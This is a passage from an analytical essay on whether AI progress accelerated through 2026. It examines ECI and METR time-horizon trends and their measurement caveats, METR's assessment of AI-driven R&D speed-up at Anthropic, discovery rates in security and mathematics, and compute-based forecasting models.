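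The pace was almost the same in both halves of that period. The record rose at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The scores are too uncertain to rule out a modest increase, but a doubling of the pace would have been obvious. The ECI record up to the summer of 2026 therefore fits a single change of pace in 2024 well, but doesn't fit continued sharp acceleration.

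The autumn scores are harder to fit into that account. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The straight line predicted 168 for that week, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and at the top of the range. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, which makes it less likely that Fable 5.2's score was a fluke. From June to November, the record rose at a rate of about 27 points a year.

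An earlier jump was less dramatic than it first looked. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, partly from internal benchmarks, where Claude Mythos Preview was far above the trend in April 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reported that the size of the speed-up depended on where Anthropic placed the break in the trend. The pace rose 1.9-fold with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3-fold with it one model later, at Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend line.

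In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cited an outside estimate that put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's scale, compared with a trend value of 159.5 for that week. He considered four explanations for the jump on Anthropic's version of the scale. It could be a fluke, possibly with Anthropic catching up after a slow period. Anthropic could have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep doing. The model could have learned general skills for long tasks, or AI could already have been speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd thought the fluke and the large training run were the most plausible. The same explanations could apply to Fable 5.2, though a single company's training run is a less convincing explanation now that two companies have reached the same level.

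A few more model releases should make it clearer whether AI is improving faster. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but they assumed a single, abrupt change, which real data may not show.

METR's time horizon data don't settle whether progress is accelerating either. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to the data: steady exponential growth, two kinds of superexponential growth and an S-curve that levels off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart. The analysis also tried a curve that reaches infinity on some date, but the data gave almost no information about that date. A METR researcher replied that the record back to 2019 should favour exponential growth or something only slightly faster. When the analyst added the older models, the curves still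 fitted about equally well, and a kink appeared that none of these smooth curves could easily fit.

There is reason to expect progress to slow again. A developer that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold without adding much to its total bill. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the compute, further growth requires a larger budget. If this cheap growth drove the speed-up after 2024, progress should fall back towards its earlier pace and depend more on money. ECI scores showed no sign of such a slowdown by November 2026.

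The argument that the trend will keep bending upward starts from how people divide work. Planned Obsolescence points out that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but they can split a month-long software project fairly well. AI agents that can reliably finish tasks of about 80 hours might therefore manage much longer projects by splitting up the work and keeping good records. Time horizon would then grow superexponentially even if the underlying models improved at a steady pace. A commenter on Todd's article objected that junior programmers who can handle tasks of several weeks can't necessarily guide a project for years as well as senior ones can. The objection seems right for work that depends on judgement about the whole project, and much weaker for work with a precise specification.

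AI could also keep progress accelerating by speeding up AI research. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR's November 2026 estimate was that AI research inside Anthropic was running about 1.9 times as fast as before.

### How much depends on modelling choices

The curve that METR fits can lower a model's estimated time horizon when the model does better on short tasks. As an experiment, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve slope more gently, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

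The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Some of the longest tasks are probably in the set because somebody overestimated how long they take, which inflates the strongest models' 50% horizons. Correcting for this might cut those horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

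These corrections mostly lower the newest models' scores, so true growth is probably a little slower than the published trend. They are much too small to remove the acceleration. At a doubling time of 89 days, time horizon grows about 290-fold in two years, compared with 13-fold at 196 days. For that difference to be entirely error, METR would have to have overstated the latest horizon about 22-fold relative to the one two years earlier. Cutting only the latest horizon by 60% would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 106. The errors matter far more for judging whether growth is still speeding up, because they are largest for the newest models.

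Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticised METR for relying on a small and biased sample of people to time its tasks. A biased sample can distort the estimated length of the horizons. On tasks from METR's own code, for example, its staff were about ten times as fast as the people it hired. But if every task time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) acknowledged that systematic errors on long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

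Estimates at higher reliability are even less certain. According to the reanalysis of METR's data, the published 80% horizons were too long by a factor of about ten. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found them too short by a factor of about two. The two models treated tasks without human timings differently, which may account for much of the gap. Even the larger correction would mainly lower the whole trend line, and the reanalysis found that it delayed future milestones by only about a year.

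### Capability has no natural unit

As the essay on the missing y-axis argues, there is no unit of AI capability comparable to the degree or the metre. A pupil who gets six answers out of ten right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it would be absurd to conclude that the first is 50% better. Benchmarks can likewise rank AI models without showing how much better one is than another.

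In the ECI, the distances between models depend on the choice of S-curve. Epoch AI uses the standard logistic curve, but other shapes can fit the scores about as well. According to the essay, the logarithm of METR's time horizon rises almost in step with the share of tasks a model solves, and each extra 6% of tasks corresponds to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. A steady rise in test scores therefore appears as exponential growth when the same results are graphed in hours.

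Measuring progress by time horizon in minutes can lead to odd conclusions. In the figures the essay uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. That increase is larger in minutes than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, but it is about 9% of the distance from GPT-2 to Opus 4.6 when measured in doublings. The essay suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. If so, exponential growth in time horizon could reflect steady growth in ability.

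Measuring capability on a different scale can straighten any smoothly rising curve or bend any straight line without changing how the models rank. Whether capability in general is growing superexponentially therefore depends on the scale. Dates, such as the year AI can first do month-long tasks, are safer to use because they don't change with the scale.

A sudden break in the trend is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the scale, because smoothly rescaling the scores would not remove it. Steady progress would produce a break only if the scale itself changed abruptly at the level models reached in 2024. According to the essay, this may be true of both METR's scale and the ECI. METR's shortest tasks come from one collection and most of the longer ones from another, and the longer tasks seem to separate models more sharply. Progress appears to speed up at about the point where models finish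 the collection of short tasks. Many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning were added to the ECI from 2024 onwards, and on average they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. They may also favour the skills in which reasoning models are strong.

According to the essay, its evidence is far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would look much the same. The objection is also stronger against METR than against the ECI. Epoch AI's formula gives each benchmark its own slope, which should account for differences in sharpness, whereas METR fits one slope per model across both collections. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark, not joined from separate collections, so its result fits the essay's explanation and Epoch AI's equally well.

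Comparing the dates when models reached the same score offers a partial check, because the gap in time doesn't depend on how much progress a point represents. On Epoch AI's central estimates, o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the first non-reasoning model to pass that level was GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Benchmarks that favour reasoning could still have exaggerated this lead of more than five months. The lead is evidence of a real jump when reasoning models arrived, but weaker evidence of how fast they improved afterwards.

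The essay describes revenue as the least bad measure, because a dollar at least has an agreed meaning. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Part of the rise in the growth rate came from Anthropic, which was growing faster and made up a larger share of the total. Revenue also depends on prices, marketing and the supply of chips, so its growth can accelerate without any change in how fast the models improve.

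### Tasks that a computer can mark

The three measures that accelerated are mostly about programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that companies deliberately target these subjects, and that a computer can easily check the answers. Automatic checking makes a benchmark cheap to run, and reinforcement learning relies on it to reward a model, so developers can most easily train for the tasks that researchers can most easily measure. METR notes that a benchmark could avoid this bias only if its tasks were more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which would be hard.

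Automatic checks can also overstate how well AI performs. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes* examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software projects, and found that the projects' maintainers would not accept roughly half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

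Some critics suspect that companies train models more directly for the test. *How to game the METR plot* noted that only 14 of METR's tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025, and that their topics were public. A company could improve its score by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. METR has since recalculated its results without the roughly 15% of tasks that are fully public. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by no more than 5–10%, which is evidence against widespread training on the published tasks. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to a little over seven hours. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did extremely well, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. This check can't detect training on similar tasks. Such training may also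 make models better at real programming, but the higher scores wouldn't show that they are improving as fast at everything else.

AI's level of ability varies between fields. METR found time horizons for mathematics close to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, each starting from a different level, so the gap alone doesn't show slower progress. It is less clear whether those trends also steepened in 2024, because Epoch AI lacked benchmarks outside programming and mathematics that covered enough generations of models to test this properly.

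## Evidence from inside AI companies and from the rate of discoveries

Public benchmark scores measure models that developers finished weeks or months earlier, and they don't measure whether AI is speeding up the research behind those models. AI companies have more direct evidence in their internal records, but they publish little of it. Outsiders can also count discoveries. If AI makes researchers faster, the result should eventually be more software flaws found, more theorems proved and faster programs.

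### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed internal evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the project took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. METR accepted no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague checked that person's work.

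Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes benchmark scores for internal models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, code volume and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed key staff about 15 times, but the interviews excluded the most sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a few items and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

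In the main published result, scores for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also considered evidence it couldn't publish, and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

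METR had reasons to expect a smaller change, which it explains in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation published by uncutnews.ch. Research has diminishing returns and progress depends on compute, so a marked acceleration would probably require a large increase in some other input. METR's team members still disagree, but most now accept the estimate of about two.

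Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, covering intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster.

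Readers can therefore examine the trend in benchmark scores but have to take METR's word for much of its account of the causes. Publishing all the evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of what was redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### What caused the speed-up

METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance and none to faster growth in training compute. Anthropic used more compute than before, but compute growing at the same percentage rate would sustain the old pace of progress, not double it.

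If METR's 80% is treated as a simple share of the 90% increase, AI help alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR calls its 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Some of the evidence for AI's role is public. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the speed-up began around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that the team found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked. According to Anthropic's figures, by August 2026 Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. But staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people.

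The timing also fits the possibility that Anthropic simply got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's change of pace when reasoning models arrived in 2024 was really a change at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no break then, but showed one of about the same size in late 2025. For both companies, the trend was fairly straight before and after the break. Nobody credited AI agents with the earlier break, because agents were too weak at the time.

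This is a serious alternative to METR's account. Rodriguez argues that a one-off cause such as a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it lasted, yet OpenAI's faster pace also lasted. METR's estimate also falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been partly catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals did.

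The two accounts lead to different forecasts. If the cause was a late start with reinforcement learning, Anthropic's pace should change once and then hold steady. If the cause was help from AI, which should increase as the models improve, the pace should keep rising, and OpenAI should show a second break of its own. Both companies' models scored high in November, which could be the beginning of one, but two scores are too few to tell.

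METR found no sign that a shortage of compute, data or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. A loss of funding could still create a shortage of compute.

### The estimate without unreleased models

The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and their training runs finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-times speed-up, in the technical documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae, METR said its own figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

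The shape of the trend is also less certain when only public models are counted. Mowshowitz acknowledges that the public scores could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after. The philosopher Toby Ord allowed for a one-off gain from Mythos's larger training run and, according to Rodriguez, found that the underlying pace was only 1.4 times the old one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart several ways and found that a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits the data well.

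With the unreleased models included, Anthropic's scores kept rising quickly after the jump, so a one-time jump alone is hard to defend as an explanation. But these models may add less evidence than three separate models would. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and scores less than two points apart from theirs, so they are probably versions of the same underlying models.

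Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were only the part of the evidence METR could publish. METR says the redacted material made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't check this. Claude Fable 5.2's later record on Epoch AI's index is public, and it makes it harder to argue that nothing changed after Mythos Preview.

### Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace

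The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy contains a threshold at two. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

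Anthropic's August risk report had put the speed-up below two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures, according to Rodriguez. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed from current models. In the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold. The announcement is therefore a forecast by the company with the best data,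 not a new measurement. METR's benchmark estimate has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

### Staff estimates and lines of code

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls on the company's Slack, people using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

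People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR experiment in early 2025, open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a follow-up with 47 newly recruited programmers, METR (2026) measured a speedup of only 4%, with a confidence interval that included zero. This probably understates the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. So neither asking programmers nor running a trial gives a reliable answer. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

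Counts of code look more objective. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), in a July note for METR, tried to work out what this means for research. He assumed that AI helps only with coding and that researchers divide their time sensibly. If code output rises by a factor *M*, and coding used to take up a share β of researchers' time, their total output rises by

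U = M^β.

With *M* at 8 and half their time spent on coding, researchers become 2.8 times as productive. That figure would be 1.9 if they had spent 30% of their time on coding, and 4.3 if 70%.

Kwa's estimate stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of assumptions about whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it can't, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have greatly increased their output per hour of coding for them to produce eight times as much code. If it can, they will have spent more time coding, with a smaller gain per hour.

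The larger problem is deciding what counts as useful code. In METR's experiment, programmers wrote roughly 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. AI also makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered to write before. At METR, for example, people have used it to redo a project's entire statistical analysis just to check one result. Nate Rush, who disagreed with Kwa's conclusion, thought the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5-fold.

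Faster researchers still need compute for their experiments. Kwa cites a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that, with compute held constant, the pace of research is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. The table applies both formulas to researchers who spend half their time coding.

| Increase in useful code | Researchers' speed-up | Overall research speed-up |
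|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (all code counts in full) | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 4.4-fold (after correcting for longer code) | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2.5-fold (Rush's suggestion) | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The same eightfold rise could therefore mean that research overall is 30% or 80% faster. Kwa estimated the researchers' speed-up at about 2.5 times, which corresponds to an overall speed-up of about 1.7 times. He doubted that wordier code could explain much of the recent increase, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was only 2.5 times the old level. If the 12-fold figure from the Slack polls accurately measured the researchers' speed-up, Greenblatt's formula would give an overall speed-up of almost four times, twice METR's central estimate.

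Evidence from other companies suggests that benchmark gains don't carry over fully to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examined data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and found that models completed much shorter tasks than time-horizon forecasts implied. At 80% reliability, task length at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend had predicted. This is a good reason to distrust those extrapolations, but it isn't evidence that progress is steady, because growth can fall short of a steep forecast and still be speeding up.

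### The August survey of discoveries

In August 2026, METR looked for acceleration outside AI companies by comparing the pace of public discoveries before and after January 2026. It counted discoveries whether or not AI had helped make them. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that some mistakes probably remained after its checks.

Reports of security flaws rose most sharply. The table covers cURL (a data transfer tool), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser, and Microsoft's products. The last column shows each partial year's figures as an annual rate.

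| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | 2026 rate relative to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times |

Published credits link AI to 15 of the 36 cURL flaws and at least 18 of the 39 in OpenSSL, but only 11% of those in Firefox and about 1% of Microsoft's. Incomplete credits may explain part of the gap. More flaws also don't mean proportionally more danger. In the first half of 2026, the security company VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed flaws than in the previous six months but only 10% more that attackers were known to have exploited, though attackers often don't exploit a flaw until months later.

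Mathematics had sped up somewhat by August. The number of new preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. Because a paper count can double without any increase in important results, METR also checked old lists of open problems. AI had helped to settle three listed problems in 2026. One was the Jacobian conjecture, and the other two were from a list of 100 by the mathematician Ben Green, though one of those was only half of a larger problem. Mathematicians had been solving just under two of Green's problems a year. METR called this weak evidence. The pace had slowed on a list of 78 problems in computational geometry.

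METR found no clear acceleration in software optimisation:

- The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 points a year since 2013 on Elo, the standard rating scale for chess. Its developers had credited a language model with just one change, a 0.6% gain in speed.
- In the nanoGPT contest to train a small language model quickly, AI had made five credited contributions, which accounted for a small share of the overall gain.
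- Gurobi, a commercial solver for planning and scheduling problems, became 13% faster in its 2022 release and 0.6% faster in its 2025 release.
- The best known exponent for matrix multiplication, a measure of how quickly the work grows with the size of the matrices, had barely moved since 1990.

### Why some fields sped up and others didn't

One of the four explanations METR considered is that people have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws than on using it for anything else. Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing them, and nobody has spent anywhere near that much on Stockfish. If spending explains the difference, the rate of discovery depends partly on budgets and could fall if they were cut.

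Some problems may also be harder for AI. A flaw anywhere in a large program counts as a discovery, whereas an improvement to Stockfish has to beat 13 years of tuning. But this explanation does not fit well with a January 2026 study in which Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a simple model and very little compute to improve on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried. METR said it was puzzled by the lack of a wider effect.

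Secrecy is a plausible explanation for AI research itself. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one part of Gemini's training software by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped make text generation more than 15% more efficient. Companies have strong reasons to keep other gains private, and Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, among other things, from METR's assessment. But secrecy can't explain why Stockfish's progress stayed flat, because Stockfish is an open project.

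Poor data could hide an acceleration in some fields. Gurobi publishes only one release a year, and the rules or participants in a contest can change. But the Stockfish data are unusually good, because a third party tests each development version in 20,000 games against the same opponent on the same machine. Stockfish's steady rate of improvement is decent evidence that AI had not sped up every kind of optimisation by August.

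### The mathematics results of October and November

METR's verdict on mathematics was out of date within three months. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew the three after a sign error was found. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

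In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that Anthropic used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The hypothesis is on three of the famous lists METR had examined, including the Millennium Prize Problems, of which mathematicians had previously solved only one.

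These results are strong evidence that mathematics is moving faster, but they don't give a precise rate. OpenAI released hundreds of results on one day, so the public record would show a jump even if the model's abilities had improved gradually. Standard tests missed much of the change. Rodriguez reports that METR observed that AI's mathematics scores had not started rising much faster, even as AI began solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

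The matrix multiplication exponent also fell abruptly. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to about 2.3713. In October, OpenAI published a method that lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large as those six combined. In November the company released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, as Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). METR had called this series flat before the October drop, which was the largest in decades and, given the proof, the last.

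METR had grouped this series with software optimisation, but researchers improve it by proving theorems. A lower exponent is also guaranteed to reduce computation only for very large matrices, so it doesn't necessarily make AI training faster. The new result is evidence of acceleration in mathematics, and it doesn't overturn the August finding for Stockfish, nanoGPT or the solvers. But it makes that finding a less reliable guide to the future, because the exponent had looked just as flat two months before OpenAI's model improved it.

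## Models that link spending and research effort to AI progress

Spending on AI kept growing throughout the years these measurements cover, so they don't show what would happen if that growth stopped. Predicting that requires a model of how research inputs turn into progress. Most of these models start from the same equation and disagree mainly about whether AI can make up for a shortage of compute.

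### The ideas production function

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation, now called an ideas production function, for how research produces new technology. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β).

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much compute for the same performance, and dA/dt is its rate of improvement. *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of improvement. λ is usually lower than 1 because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero, the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain as *A* rises.

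Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is δ × R^λ / A^β. This stays constant only if R^λ rises as fast as A^β, which means that

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of R.

λ/β is the return to research, meaning the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. In Bloom and colleagues' data on computer chips, density grew 35% a year while research effort grew about 7%, which implies a return of about five.

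If effort stops growing, progress continues but slows. Suppose λ and β are both 1 and algorithmic efficiency has been tripling every year. If effort then stays constant, the next tripling takes 1.8 years and the one after that takes 5.5 years.

### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this equation to predict what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizon. They assumed that time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is then

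growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of A),

where γ is the percentage by which time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

They also assumed that compute for experiments is the only input that limits algorithmic research. By Jones's equation, algorithmic efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experiments keep the same shares of a company's research compute, the two terms combine into

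growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

Time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is about 0.45, so using ten times as much training compute with the same algorithms makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

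The assumption about experiments is the most debatable because it leaves out researchers, whether human or AI, and so rules out research feedback. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model holds only until such feedback takes over. When they added human staff to the model, halving compute growth reduced time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

To test whether γ is constant, the researchers needed models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 both come in several sizes that fit this description fairly well. The researchers mostly estimated the models' time horizons from other benchmarks, though they also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does. If γ is constant, each family forms a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, and the two lines have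 the same slope.

A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, which covered about a 10,000-fold range of compute. The line flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so some sizes used their compute more efficiently than others. Correcting for this raised the variation explained to 95%. The fit is good but comes from only two model families, both older than the reasoning models that now set the records.

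### The scenario based on OpenAI's projections

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending would keep growing after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate and that the computing power a dollar buys would keep rising at its past rate. In this scenario, compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and then more slowly.

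With slower compute growth, AI reaches month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it reaches them seven years later than the trend predicts. This delay is longer because the 80% time horizon starts further behind, so more of the progress has to come after compute growth has slowed. Delays would also be longer if the slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, and AI would then reach week-long tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

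The 2033 date already looks too late. In February 2026, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, less than four doublings short of a month. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2028, and at the 89-day pace it would do so in early 2027. The scenario's slowdown would then come too late to matter much. The model's 80% time horizon was about 1.2 hours, a little over seven doublings short of a month. AI would reach a month at that reliability by late 2027 at the 89-day pace. At the seven-month pace it would take until 2030, so a slowdown in 2028 could still cause a long delay.

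### How long a cut delays progress

The proportional model gives a simple rule for temporary funding shocks. Suppose the growth rate of compute drops to a fraction *r* of normal for *D* years and then recovers. During those years, AI makes only rD years' worth of normal progress, so every later milestone is late by

delay = D × (1 − r).

Halving compute growth for two years therefore costs one year. If only a share *s* of progress depends on compute, and the rest continues as before, the delay is

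delay = s × D × (1 − r).

When compute falls, *r* is negative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every seven months. At that rate, a developer whose compute halves over one year loses the twelve months of growth it would have had and needs seven more months to return to its starting level.

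| What happens to compute | All progress depends on compute | Three quarters does | Half does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth halves for two years | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Growth stops for two years | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| Compute halves over one year, then grows normally | 19 months | 14 months | 9.5 months |

Whitfill and colleagues' version with human staff corresponds to a share of about 90%, close to the first column.

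The rule assumes that growth returns to its old rate and that nobody later buys the chips that went unbought during the slowdown. If investors later buy those chips as well as the new ones, compute returns to its old path and the delay eventually disappears. If growth stays low, the delay keeps increasing.

The slowdown would also arrive gradually, because under Jones's equation algorithmic progress takes time to adjust to a new level of research effort. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that half of the adjustment takes months when inputs are growing quickly, and longer when they are growing slowly. New models might therefore improve almost as fast as before in the first months of a cut, and algorithmic research might stay slow for a while after the money returned, but the eventual delay would be the same.

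The rule doesn't require exponential growth. If a cut slows research by the same factor at every level of capability, an accelerating curve keeps its shape and moves later. But the loss of capability on any given date is larger because the curve is steeper.

### What the 2026 evidence does to the model

In the proportional model, AI can't improve twice as fast unless compute grows twice as fast. METR's finding at Anthropic contradicts this, since METR attributed none of the company's speed-up to faster compute growth. The assumption that time horizon grows at a constant rate has also failed, because its doubling time is much shorter among models released since 2024.

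If reasoning models caused the change, the proportional model could still hold with a higher γ. Developers would get more from each increase in compute, and halving compute growth would halve the new, faster pace. If help from AI caused the change, the model needs to include that help as an input.

That input also requires compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months. A company could therefore speed up by giving more of its compute to AI systems that do research, even if its total compute grew no faster. It could also slow down badly if it lost the compute those systems run on. METR's finding is good evidence against strict proportionality, but it doesn't show that progress would survive a funding cut.

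### When research feedback sustains itself

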